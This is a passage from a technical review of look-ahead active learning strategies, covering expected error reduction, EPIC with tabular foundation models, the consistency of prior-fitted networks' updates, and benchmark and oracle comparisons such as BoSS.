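The oracle gained a large lead with only ten labels, but some of that lead comes from how Bakker and colleagues measured it. The oracle chose examples by their effect on the same 200 test examples that determined its final accuracy. Some of the 7,432 mushrooms it could choose from would improve those 200 predictions by luck, and the oracle would pick them. A strategy without access to the test set could not reproduce that part of the lead.

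The method also keeps the retraining inside the query loop. For each new label, the program simulates 300 pools averaging 50 examples each, which requires about 15,000 retrainings. Exact expected error reduction on the waveform data would take about 5,800 retrainings. Each step took under two minutes with logistic regression, mostly spent measuring gains, but Bakker and colleagues consider the method infeasible for large networks. They suggest learning the scores with a simple classifier and transferring them to a more powerful one, but did not test this.

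The method also needs labels for the 100 examples used to measure gains. Neither the classifier nor the other strategies could train on these examples, but in a project that began with 200 labels, uncertainty sampling could have used all 200. In return, the method allows a choice of objective, since the program can measure gains in any quantity it can calculate, including accuracy on a rare class.

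### Labels as input

A neural process can also predict the classes themselves. The labelled examples are then its context, and it learns a new label when the program adds that example to the context. The tabular foundation models behind Frey's EPIC work this way. Researchers also call such models, TabPFN among them, prior-fitted networks, because they are trained on artificial tables drawn from a chosen distribution, the prior. A language model with labelled examples in its prompt can do the same for text.

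With $\theta$ for the fixed weights and $D$ for the labelled examples in the context, expected error reduction under log loss becomes

$$\mathrm{EER}(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, D) \sum_{x'} H\Big(p_\theta\big(\cdot \mid x', D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)\Big).$$

The score is the same as before, but $D \cup \{(x,y)\}$ is now an input to one network instead of the training set for another. With 1,000 candidates and 10 classes, there are 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 contexts, which require 10,000 forward passes instead of the 10,000 training runs that retraining would require. Each pass gives predictions for the whole evaluation set, and one more pass gives the current probabilities of the candidates' labels.

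These passes take more computation than an ordinary classifier's because the network processes all the labelled examples each time. Frey also averages eight versions of each prediction, which would raise the count to 80,000 passes. At the speed of Frey's runs on the larger datasets, 10,000 contexts of up to 100 labelled rows would take roughly 12 minutes on one graphics card. Treerath and Pittorino (2026) note in *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the context length, so with ten times as many labels, each pass could take up to 100 times as much computation.

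Treerath and Pittorino were the first to study TabPFN systematically in active learning, but they used it with ordinary query strategies based on uncertainty and diversity. With up to 100 labels, TabPFN methods had the best average performance on 18 of 20 datasets, compared with boosted decision trees retrained every round. Much of this advantage came from the network rather than from the choice of examples to label. On three datasets, TabPFN trained on randomly chosen examples matched or beat every active strategy.

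Frey's EPIC does look ahead, and the formula above is one of the two terms in its score. It scores a shortlist of 64 candidates, of which a third are uncertain, a third are close to uncertain target rows and the rest are chosen at random. On the eight smallest datasets, Frey also tried scoring every unlabelled row. This took more than twice as long and lowered the average kappa over the run from 0.641 to 0.624, although the final results were similar. Frey thinks this is probably because EPIC takes the ten highest-scoring rows as a batch, and the shortlist happened to keep those ten varied. Scoring all 1,000 candidates may be worthwhile only if the program also checks for duplicates or requests one label at a time. Reducing the number of target rows from 256 to 16 made no measurable difference, so much of the calculation may be unnecessary.

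*Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses the same kind of network to choose which features to measure for a case that needs a prediction. For a patient with chest pain, the program might choose between a blood test and a scan. The measurement helps only with that patient and leaves the labelled examples in the context unchanged, whereas a label query adds to the context for all later predictions. The scores have a similar form, since both measure how much an unknown answer would reveal about a prediction. But Kobayashi and colleagues train a second part of the network to choose the next measurement directly, rather than trying every possible result of every test.

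### Whether the updates are consistent

The look-ahead score depends on small differences between the network's predictions with and without one extra label. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the predictions after each possible label average back to the current one:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, D)\; p_\theta\big(y' \mid x', D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big) = p_\theta(y' \mid x', D).$$

A prior-fitted network makes each of these predictions in a separate pass, so it satisfies this equation only as far as its training produced good approximations.

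Suppose the network gives an evaluation post a 0.6 probability of being about baseball. A candidate is equally likely to be about baseball or hockey, and labeling it would raise the network's prediction for the evaluation post to 0.9 if the label is baseball and 0.7 if it is hockey. The entropy would fall from 0.673 nats to an average of 0.468, so expected error reduction records a gain of 0.205. But the two predictions average 0.8, which is higher than the current 0.6. If that average is right, the post's probability should already be 0.8, with an entropy of 0.500. EPIC measures from this average and records a gain of 0.032. The other 0.173 nats come from the mismatch between the network's current prediction and the average of its predictions after labeling.

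Several studies have found contradictions of this kind. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) explains that adding an example to the context of these networks is not equivalent to conditioning a joint distribution on it, and measures the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Position* (2025), which argues for prior-fitted networks, drew labels from such networks' own predictions and added them to the context. These labels contain no new information, but on average the predictions became slightly narrower over the first few additions and then stabilised. A look-ahead score depends on the first addition, when this error appears. If the narrowing were equal for all candidates, it wouldn't change their ranking, but the averages don't show whether it is.

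The same paper cites a 2024 finding by Falck and colleagues that language models satisfy this property poorly. Their predictions can also change with the order of the examples in a prompt, so the position of the hypothetical example could affect its score. There is a stronger case that prior-fitted networks for tables approximate Bayesian updating. *TabMGP* (2025) relies on this to turn TabPFN's successive predictions into a distribution over unknown quantities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) takes a similar approach because the network's output alone doesn't show how uncertain its estimates are.

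Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested a different kind of consistency. They asked each network to predict a wine's quality without its colour, then compared the answer with the average of its predictions for red and white, weighted by the predicted chance of each colour. By the law of total probability, the two should be equal, but every network broke this rule on every dataset, whether it was predicting classes or numbers. The test adds a column to the table instead of a labelled row, so it doesn't measure the error in a look-ahead score, but it shows that even current networks can't be assumed to follow the law.

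A program that looks ahead can check its own network with almost no extra computation, since it has already computed every term in the equation. A large gap for a candidate means that at least one of the predictions behind its score is wrong, but the predictions can also be wrong when the gap is small. If the correct updates from 0.6 were to 0.65 and 0.55, a network that updated to 0.9 and 0.3 would pass the test and still overestimate the gain about 40 times.

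The labels that the score selects provide better evidence. If EPIC only exploited quirks of its network, its labels should be of little use to other models. Frey trained two kinds of boosted decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, on the labels that EPIC had chosen with a network called TabICL. Their final kappas were 0.530 and 0.543, compared with 0.498 and 0.525 when each chose its own labels by margin sampling. The simpler rule of labelling the rows nearest to uncertain targets, which uses no hypothetical labels, transferred almost as well, at 0.519 and 0.538. The transfer is therefore stronger evidence that EPIC chooses useful labels than that the updates behind its choices are accurate. When Frey repeated the study with TabPFN in place of TabICL, EPIC again had the highest average kappa after the last label.

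## Does looking ahead save labels?

Frey both designed and tested EPIC, and most of the other results so far also come from researchers testing their own methods. This is a weakness because they choose the datasets, settings and competing strategies, and those choices can decide the outcome. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran about 4.6 million active learning experiments, varying the dataset, starting labels, batch size, classifier and strategy. They then compared how the strategies ranked in random subsets of these experiments with how they ranked in the full set. Subsets of fewer than about 2,000 experiments could give very different rankings, while those of more than 4,000 nearly always agreed closely with the full ranking.

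Large comparisons of other people's methods are therefore better evidence, though few of them include a strategy that looks ahead.

### Simple classifiers

Yang and Loog compared nine strategies with random selection on 44 two-class datasets, using logistic regression. Each run began with one labelled example per class and added one label at a time. The score is the area under the learning curve, roughly the accuracy averaged over the run. The optimistic rule in the table is Guo and Greiner's, which scores a candidate by its most favourable label. Variance reduction picks the candidate expected to leave the least variance in the predictions.

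| Strategy | Mean score | Average rank | Datasets better / similar / worse than random | Seconds for 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.796 | 6.86 | – | 0.007 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.810 | 3.89 | 33 / 7 / 4 | 0.19 |
| Expected error reduction, log loss | 0.809 | 4.36 | 32 / 3 / 9 | 179 |
| Expected variance reduction | 0.806 | 4.84 | 32 / 3 / 9 | 511 |
| Optimistic rule | 0.791 | 6.89 | 20 / 5 / 19 | 178 |
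| Optimistic rule plus loss on labelled examples | 0.790 | 6.89 | 21 / 3 / 20 | 183 |

Expected error reduction almost matched uncertainty sampling but took over 900 times as long. The optimistic rule did no better than random selection overall, and on a tic-tac-toe dataset it scored 0.673 against 0.894. Yang and Loog tested the optimistic rule without the part of Guo and Greiner's system that changes the selection rule after an unexpected label.

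The averages hide a serious failure of expected error reduction on ImageNet. One of the 44 datasets is itself an average over 80 pairs of ImageNet categories. On these pairs, expected error reduction was significantly worse than random selection 58 times and better 15 times, while uncertainty sampling was significantly better 58 times and worse 15 times. If each pair had counted as a separate dataset, expected error reduction would have lost to random selection more often than it won.

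Expected error reduction also scored below random selection on all three pairs of newsgroups, the kind of text on which Roy and McCallum had reported their largest savings. On baseball and hockey posts it scored 0.784, against 0.793 for random selection and 0.822 for uncertainty sampling. Roy and McCallum had averaged three naive Bayes classifiers and started with six labels, whereas Yang and Loog used a single logistic regression and started with two. But on three pairs of handwritten digits, expected error reduction beat both alternatives. On 3s and 5s it scored 0.903, against 0.884 for uncertainty sampling and 0.856 for random selection.

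An artificial dataset suggests one cause of such failures. It has two large clusters in the middle and smaller ones towards the corners. If the first two labels come from the large clusters, the classifier draws the wrong boundary between them, and most strategies, including expected error reduction, keep requesting labels near that boundary. Random selection finds the small clusters by chance, and it beat all but one of the nine strategies.

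Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, found a wider gap with support vector machines. They ran 17 strategies on 26 datasets, starting with 20 labels and continuing until the pool was empty. Expected error reduction finished on 20 datasets, and uncertainty sampling had the better average rank on 19 of them. The exception was a dataset on which hardly any strategy beat random selection. On the remaining six datasets, which had between 4,601 and 11,055 examples, expected error reduction exceeded the time limit of 1,080 hours. Expected error reduction depends heavily on probabilities, and it may have performed worse here because the program must convert a support vector machine's scores into probabilities.

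Konyushkova and colleagues' learned regressor had a better average rank than uncertainty sampling on only 2 of the 26 datasets. A 2021 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues had favoured the regressor. Lu and colleagues traced the disagreement to that benchmark's version of uncertainty sampling, which used a logistic regression to choose examples for a support vector machine. They also found that the benchmark's code for random selection never shuffled the data. On a sonar dataset, this mistake lowered random selection's score from about 75% to 63%, which made every other strategy look better than it was.

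### What the deep learning comparisons leave out

Gonsior and colleagues' study covers 92 datasets and 28 implementations of query strategies, but it includes neither expected error reduction nor probabilistic active learning. One of its three classifiers is a small neural network. They dropped strategies that produced errors, handled only two classes or took too long, and they allowed five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break. Neither method is among the strategies that Jung and colleagues review for deep networks, or among those in BoSS, which were chosen partly for needing little computation.

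BAIT, which appears in both of the last two studies, is a partial exception. It doesn't estimate future error, but it does judge a batch by what the model would know after learning the labels. As Jung and colleagues set it out, BAIT looks for the batch $S$ with the smallest value of

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\Big(\sum_{x \in S} I_x\Big)^{-1} I_U\right),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrix $I_x$ measures how much a label for $x$ would reveal about the weights, and $I_U$ is the total over the pool. Suppose a model has two weights that matter equally to the pool, so that $I_U$ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal. A batch with information of 9 about the first weight and 1 about the second scores 1/9 + 1 = 1.11. A batch with 4 about each scores 0.5 and is the better choice. If the first weight mattered nine times as much to the pool, the scores would be 2 and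 2.5, and the first batch would win.

Like Cohn and colleagues' method, BAIT can look ahead without trying each possible label, because with fixed features the information a label provides doesn't depend on its value.

The other look-ahead strategies are absent from these comparisons, so the evidence for using them with deep networks comes almost entirely from tests by their inventors. Their absence doesn't show that they fail, because some of the approximations are fast enough to include.

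The comparisons also disagree on which low-compute strategy is best. Margin sampling performed best in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024), which covers images, text and tables. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tested seven strategies on ten text tasks, using fixed features from language models, and found that the ranking changed with both the features and the task. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a 2018 comparison of seven strategies on environmental sound recordings, in which only margin sampling never beat random selection. The 2026 paper calls the absence of a random baseline "a critical flaw" in any benchmark.

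### Searching for the best order

An oracle study measures how well examples could be chosen if their true labels were available in advance. If even an oracle hardly beats random selection, there is little point in designing better strategies for that task.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms*, searched for the best order for labeling a pool. Their program starts with a random order and repeatedly swaps two examples between batches or replaces a chosen example with an unused one. To score each order, it trains a network after each batch and averages the accuracy over the rounds. It keeps changes that raise this average and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. On clothing images, the search took 30,000 steps of 12 rounds each, or about 360,000 training runs.

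The table shows the average score on separate test data. The score is accuracy for the first task and F1 for the other two. F1 combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of true items that are found.

| Task | Random order | Best ordinary strategy | Searched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| Commands to an alarm clock | 0.816 | 0.858 | 0.887 |
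| Tagging words in restaurant queries | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.839 |

The searched order beat random order by a relative 7.53% on average (about 6 percentage points), and the best ordinary strategies beat random order by a relative 1.49% (about 1 percentage point). On the clothing images, no ordinary strategy beat random selection, although a much better order existed.

Part of the gain was specific to one training run. Zhou and colleagues repeated the search on two of the tasks with five sets of random starting weights, and an order found for one set tended to do worse when the network started from another. The orders still contained examples of general value, because orders found for one type of network always beat random selection when used to train a different type. The orders also shared few examples, so a pool seems to contain many good selections.

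The best orders looked much like random samples, with roughly the same mix of classes and sentence lengths as the full data. The ordinary strategies selected too many short sentences and rare classes. Zhou and colleagues restricted these strategies to whichever group of inputs was most under-represented among the labelled examples, which improved their scores by 2.95% on average. The result is mildly encouraging for look-ahead scores, since adding up a label's effect over the whole pool also favours common kinds of example.

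In *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations* (2019), by contrast, an oracle improved little on random selection when the task was to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. Zhou and colleagues point out that this oracle searched only locally and ignored the randomness of training. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the search.

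Looking one label ahead can fail even with the true labels. The oracle in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* tries a few random examples, retrains the network on each and keeps the one that most improves test accuracy. Often every example it tries makes the network worse, and it falls back on margin sampling.

### BoSS: choosing between proposed batches

BoSS, published in March 2026, compares whole batches instead of single labels. Huseljic and colleagues let ten strategies propose ten batches each. Each proposal comes from a different random part of the pool, so even a deterministic strategy produces varied batches. For each batch, the program adds the examples with their true labels, retrains only the last layer, and counts the mistakes on the test set. It then selects the batch that led to the fewest mistakes.

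They tested BoSS on ten image datasets with between 10 and 1,000 classes. Each run started with a random batch and continued for 20 more rounds, with batches of 10 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They used two pretrained networks and averaged ten runs. The table gives the accuracy with DINOv2 features, averaged over the ten datasets and over the early, middle and late rounds. TypiClust chooses typical examples from different clusters, and DropQuery combines uncertainty with variety and typicality.

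| Strategy | Early rounds | Middle rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 59.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| Margin sampling | 62.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| BADGE | 62.5% | 81.1% | 83.8% |
| TypiClust | 65.1% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| DropQuery | 65.7% | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| BAIT | 66.1% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| BoSS | 69.8% | 83.6% | 85.4% |

BAIT had the highest average of the practical strategies in all three phases, and its gain over random selection was roughly two-thirds of BoSS's. This is the best support for looking ahead in any of these comparisons, though it supports reducing variance rather than estimating error. On ImageNet, however, DropQuery did better than BAIT in the early rounds, averaging 53.0% against 51.1%. Random selection averaged 50.0% and BoSS 56.9%.

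The gap between BoSS and the practical strategies was largest on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-10 it was small by the late rounds, when BoSS reached 95.1% and BAIT 94.2%. BoSS also did well on four text datasets. On four of the image datasets, BoSS matched or beat both Zhou and colleagues' search and the one-label oracle when given about the same computing time. Zhou and colleagues' search took over 17 hours on CIFAR-10 with its recommended number of steps, while BoSS took ten minutes.

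No strategy supplied the winning batch in every round. In the early rounds, the winners came mostly from versions of TypiClust and DropQuery that use the true classes as clusters, which a real project couldn't do. Later, random batches won more often. Huseljic and colleagues take this as a sign that the specialised strategies run out of good batches to propose. It may also be partly luck, because late batches differ so little in value that any of the 100 could score highest.

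Zero-one loss worked as well as any other measure in BoSS, although it often fails in expected error reduction. The difference makes sense because labeling a whole batch usually changes some predictions, while adding a single label may change none.

### What an oracle's margin means

We shouldn't expect a real strategy to match an oracle, because it must choose examples before their labels are known. Suppose post A is equally likely to be about baseball or hockey. Labelling it would prevent 10 mistakes if it is about baseball and cause 2 if it is about hockey, for an average gain of 4. Labelling post B would prevent 5 mistakes either way. A perfect look-ahead strategy picks B and prevents 5. An oracle picks A when A is about baseball and B otherwise, so it prevents 7.5 on average. No strategy could gain the extra 2.5 without knowing A's label, however accurate its probabilities.

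Huseljic and colleagues therefore divide the gap into weaknesses that better strategies could correct and an advantage that comes only from knowing the labels. They say nobody yet has a principled way to measure the two parts separately, but two of their experiments give a rough idea. In the first, only strategies without access to labels could propose batches, though BoSS still used the true labels to choose among them. It did about as well as before on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of food photographs, it did worse at first but caught up by the end. In the second, the variant that replaced the true labels with a model's probabilities did worse on textures.

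Some of the margin also arises because BoSS, like Bakker and colleagues' oracle, chooses examples using the same test set that later measures its accuracy. The oracle in Lu and colleagues' benchmark has the same flaw, which matters more with little data. It scored 88.4% on the sonar dataset, against 77.6% for the best real strategy, but the test set had only about 83 examples. Zhou and colleagues' margin is more trustworthy in this respect because they searched with one set of examples and measured with another.

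The BoSS oracle considers only 100 batches per round and never plans beyond the current round, so its score is almost certainly below the best possible.

### Look-ahead or something cheaper

For a small dataset and a simple classifier, these comparisons favour uncertainty sampling as the default. It was at least as accurate as expected error reduction on average, failed less often and took a fraction of the time. With a large pretrained network and fixed features, BAIT has the best record in the BoSS tests, and BADGE and margin sampling are reasonable alternatives after the first few rounds. Even if labels cost more than computing, that doesn't justify expected error reduction in the simple cases, because the extra computing didn't improve accuracy there.

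Random selection is the safer choice when the first labels may mislead the classifier, as in the dataset with small hidden clusters. Its disadvantage is often small. In Yang and Loog's comparison, uncertainty sampling raised the average score by only 0.014 over random selection. Even a gain that small may save hundreds of labels late in a run, when accuracy rises slowly.

The case for looking ahead is stronger in situations that these benchmarks hardly test. They mostly draw the pool and the test examples from the same source and count every mistake equally, so a strategy gains little from knowing which predictions matter. In the papers that introduced them, EPIG and the method of Mussmann and colleagues had their largest advantages when the pool was full of irrelevant examples or the starting data were unlike the pool. An independent comparison under those conditions would test look-ahead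 more fairly than another comparison on balanced datasets.

BoSS also suggests a way to look ahead with less computation: let ordinary strategies propose batches and estimate the future error only for those. With 100 proposals, a program would retrain the last layer a few hundred or a few thousand times per round, depending on how many combinations of labels it tried for each batch. Yang and Loog's comparison includes an early version of this idea for single examples. This method shortlists examples using different mixtures of uncertainty and density, then picks from the shortlist by expected error reduction. Its mean score was 0.800, better than random selection but below both expected error reduction over the whole pool and plain uncertainty sampling.
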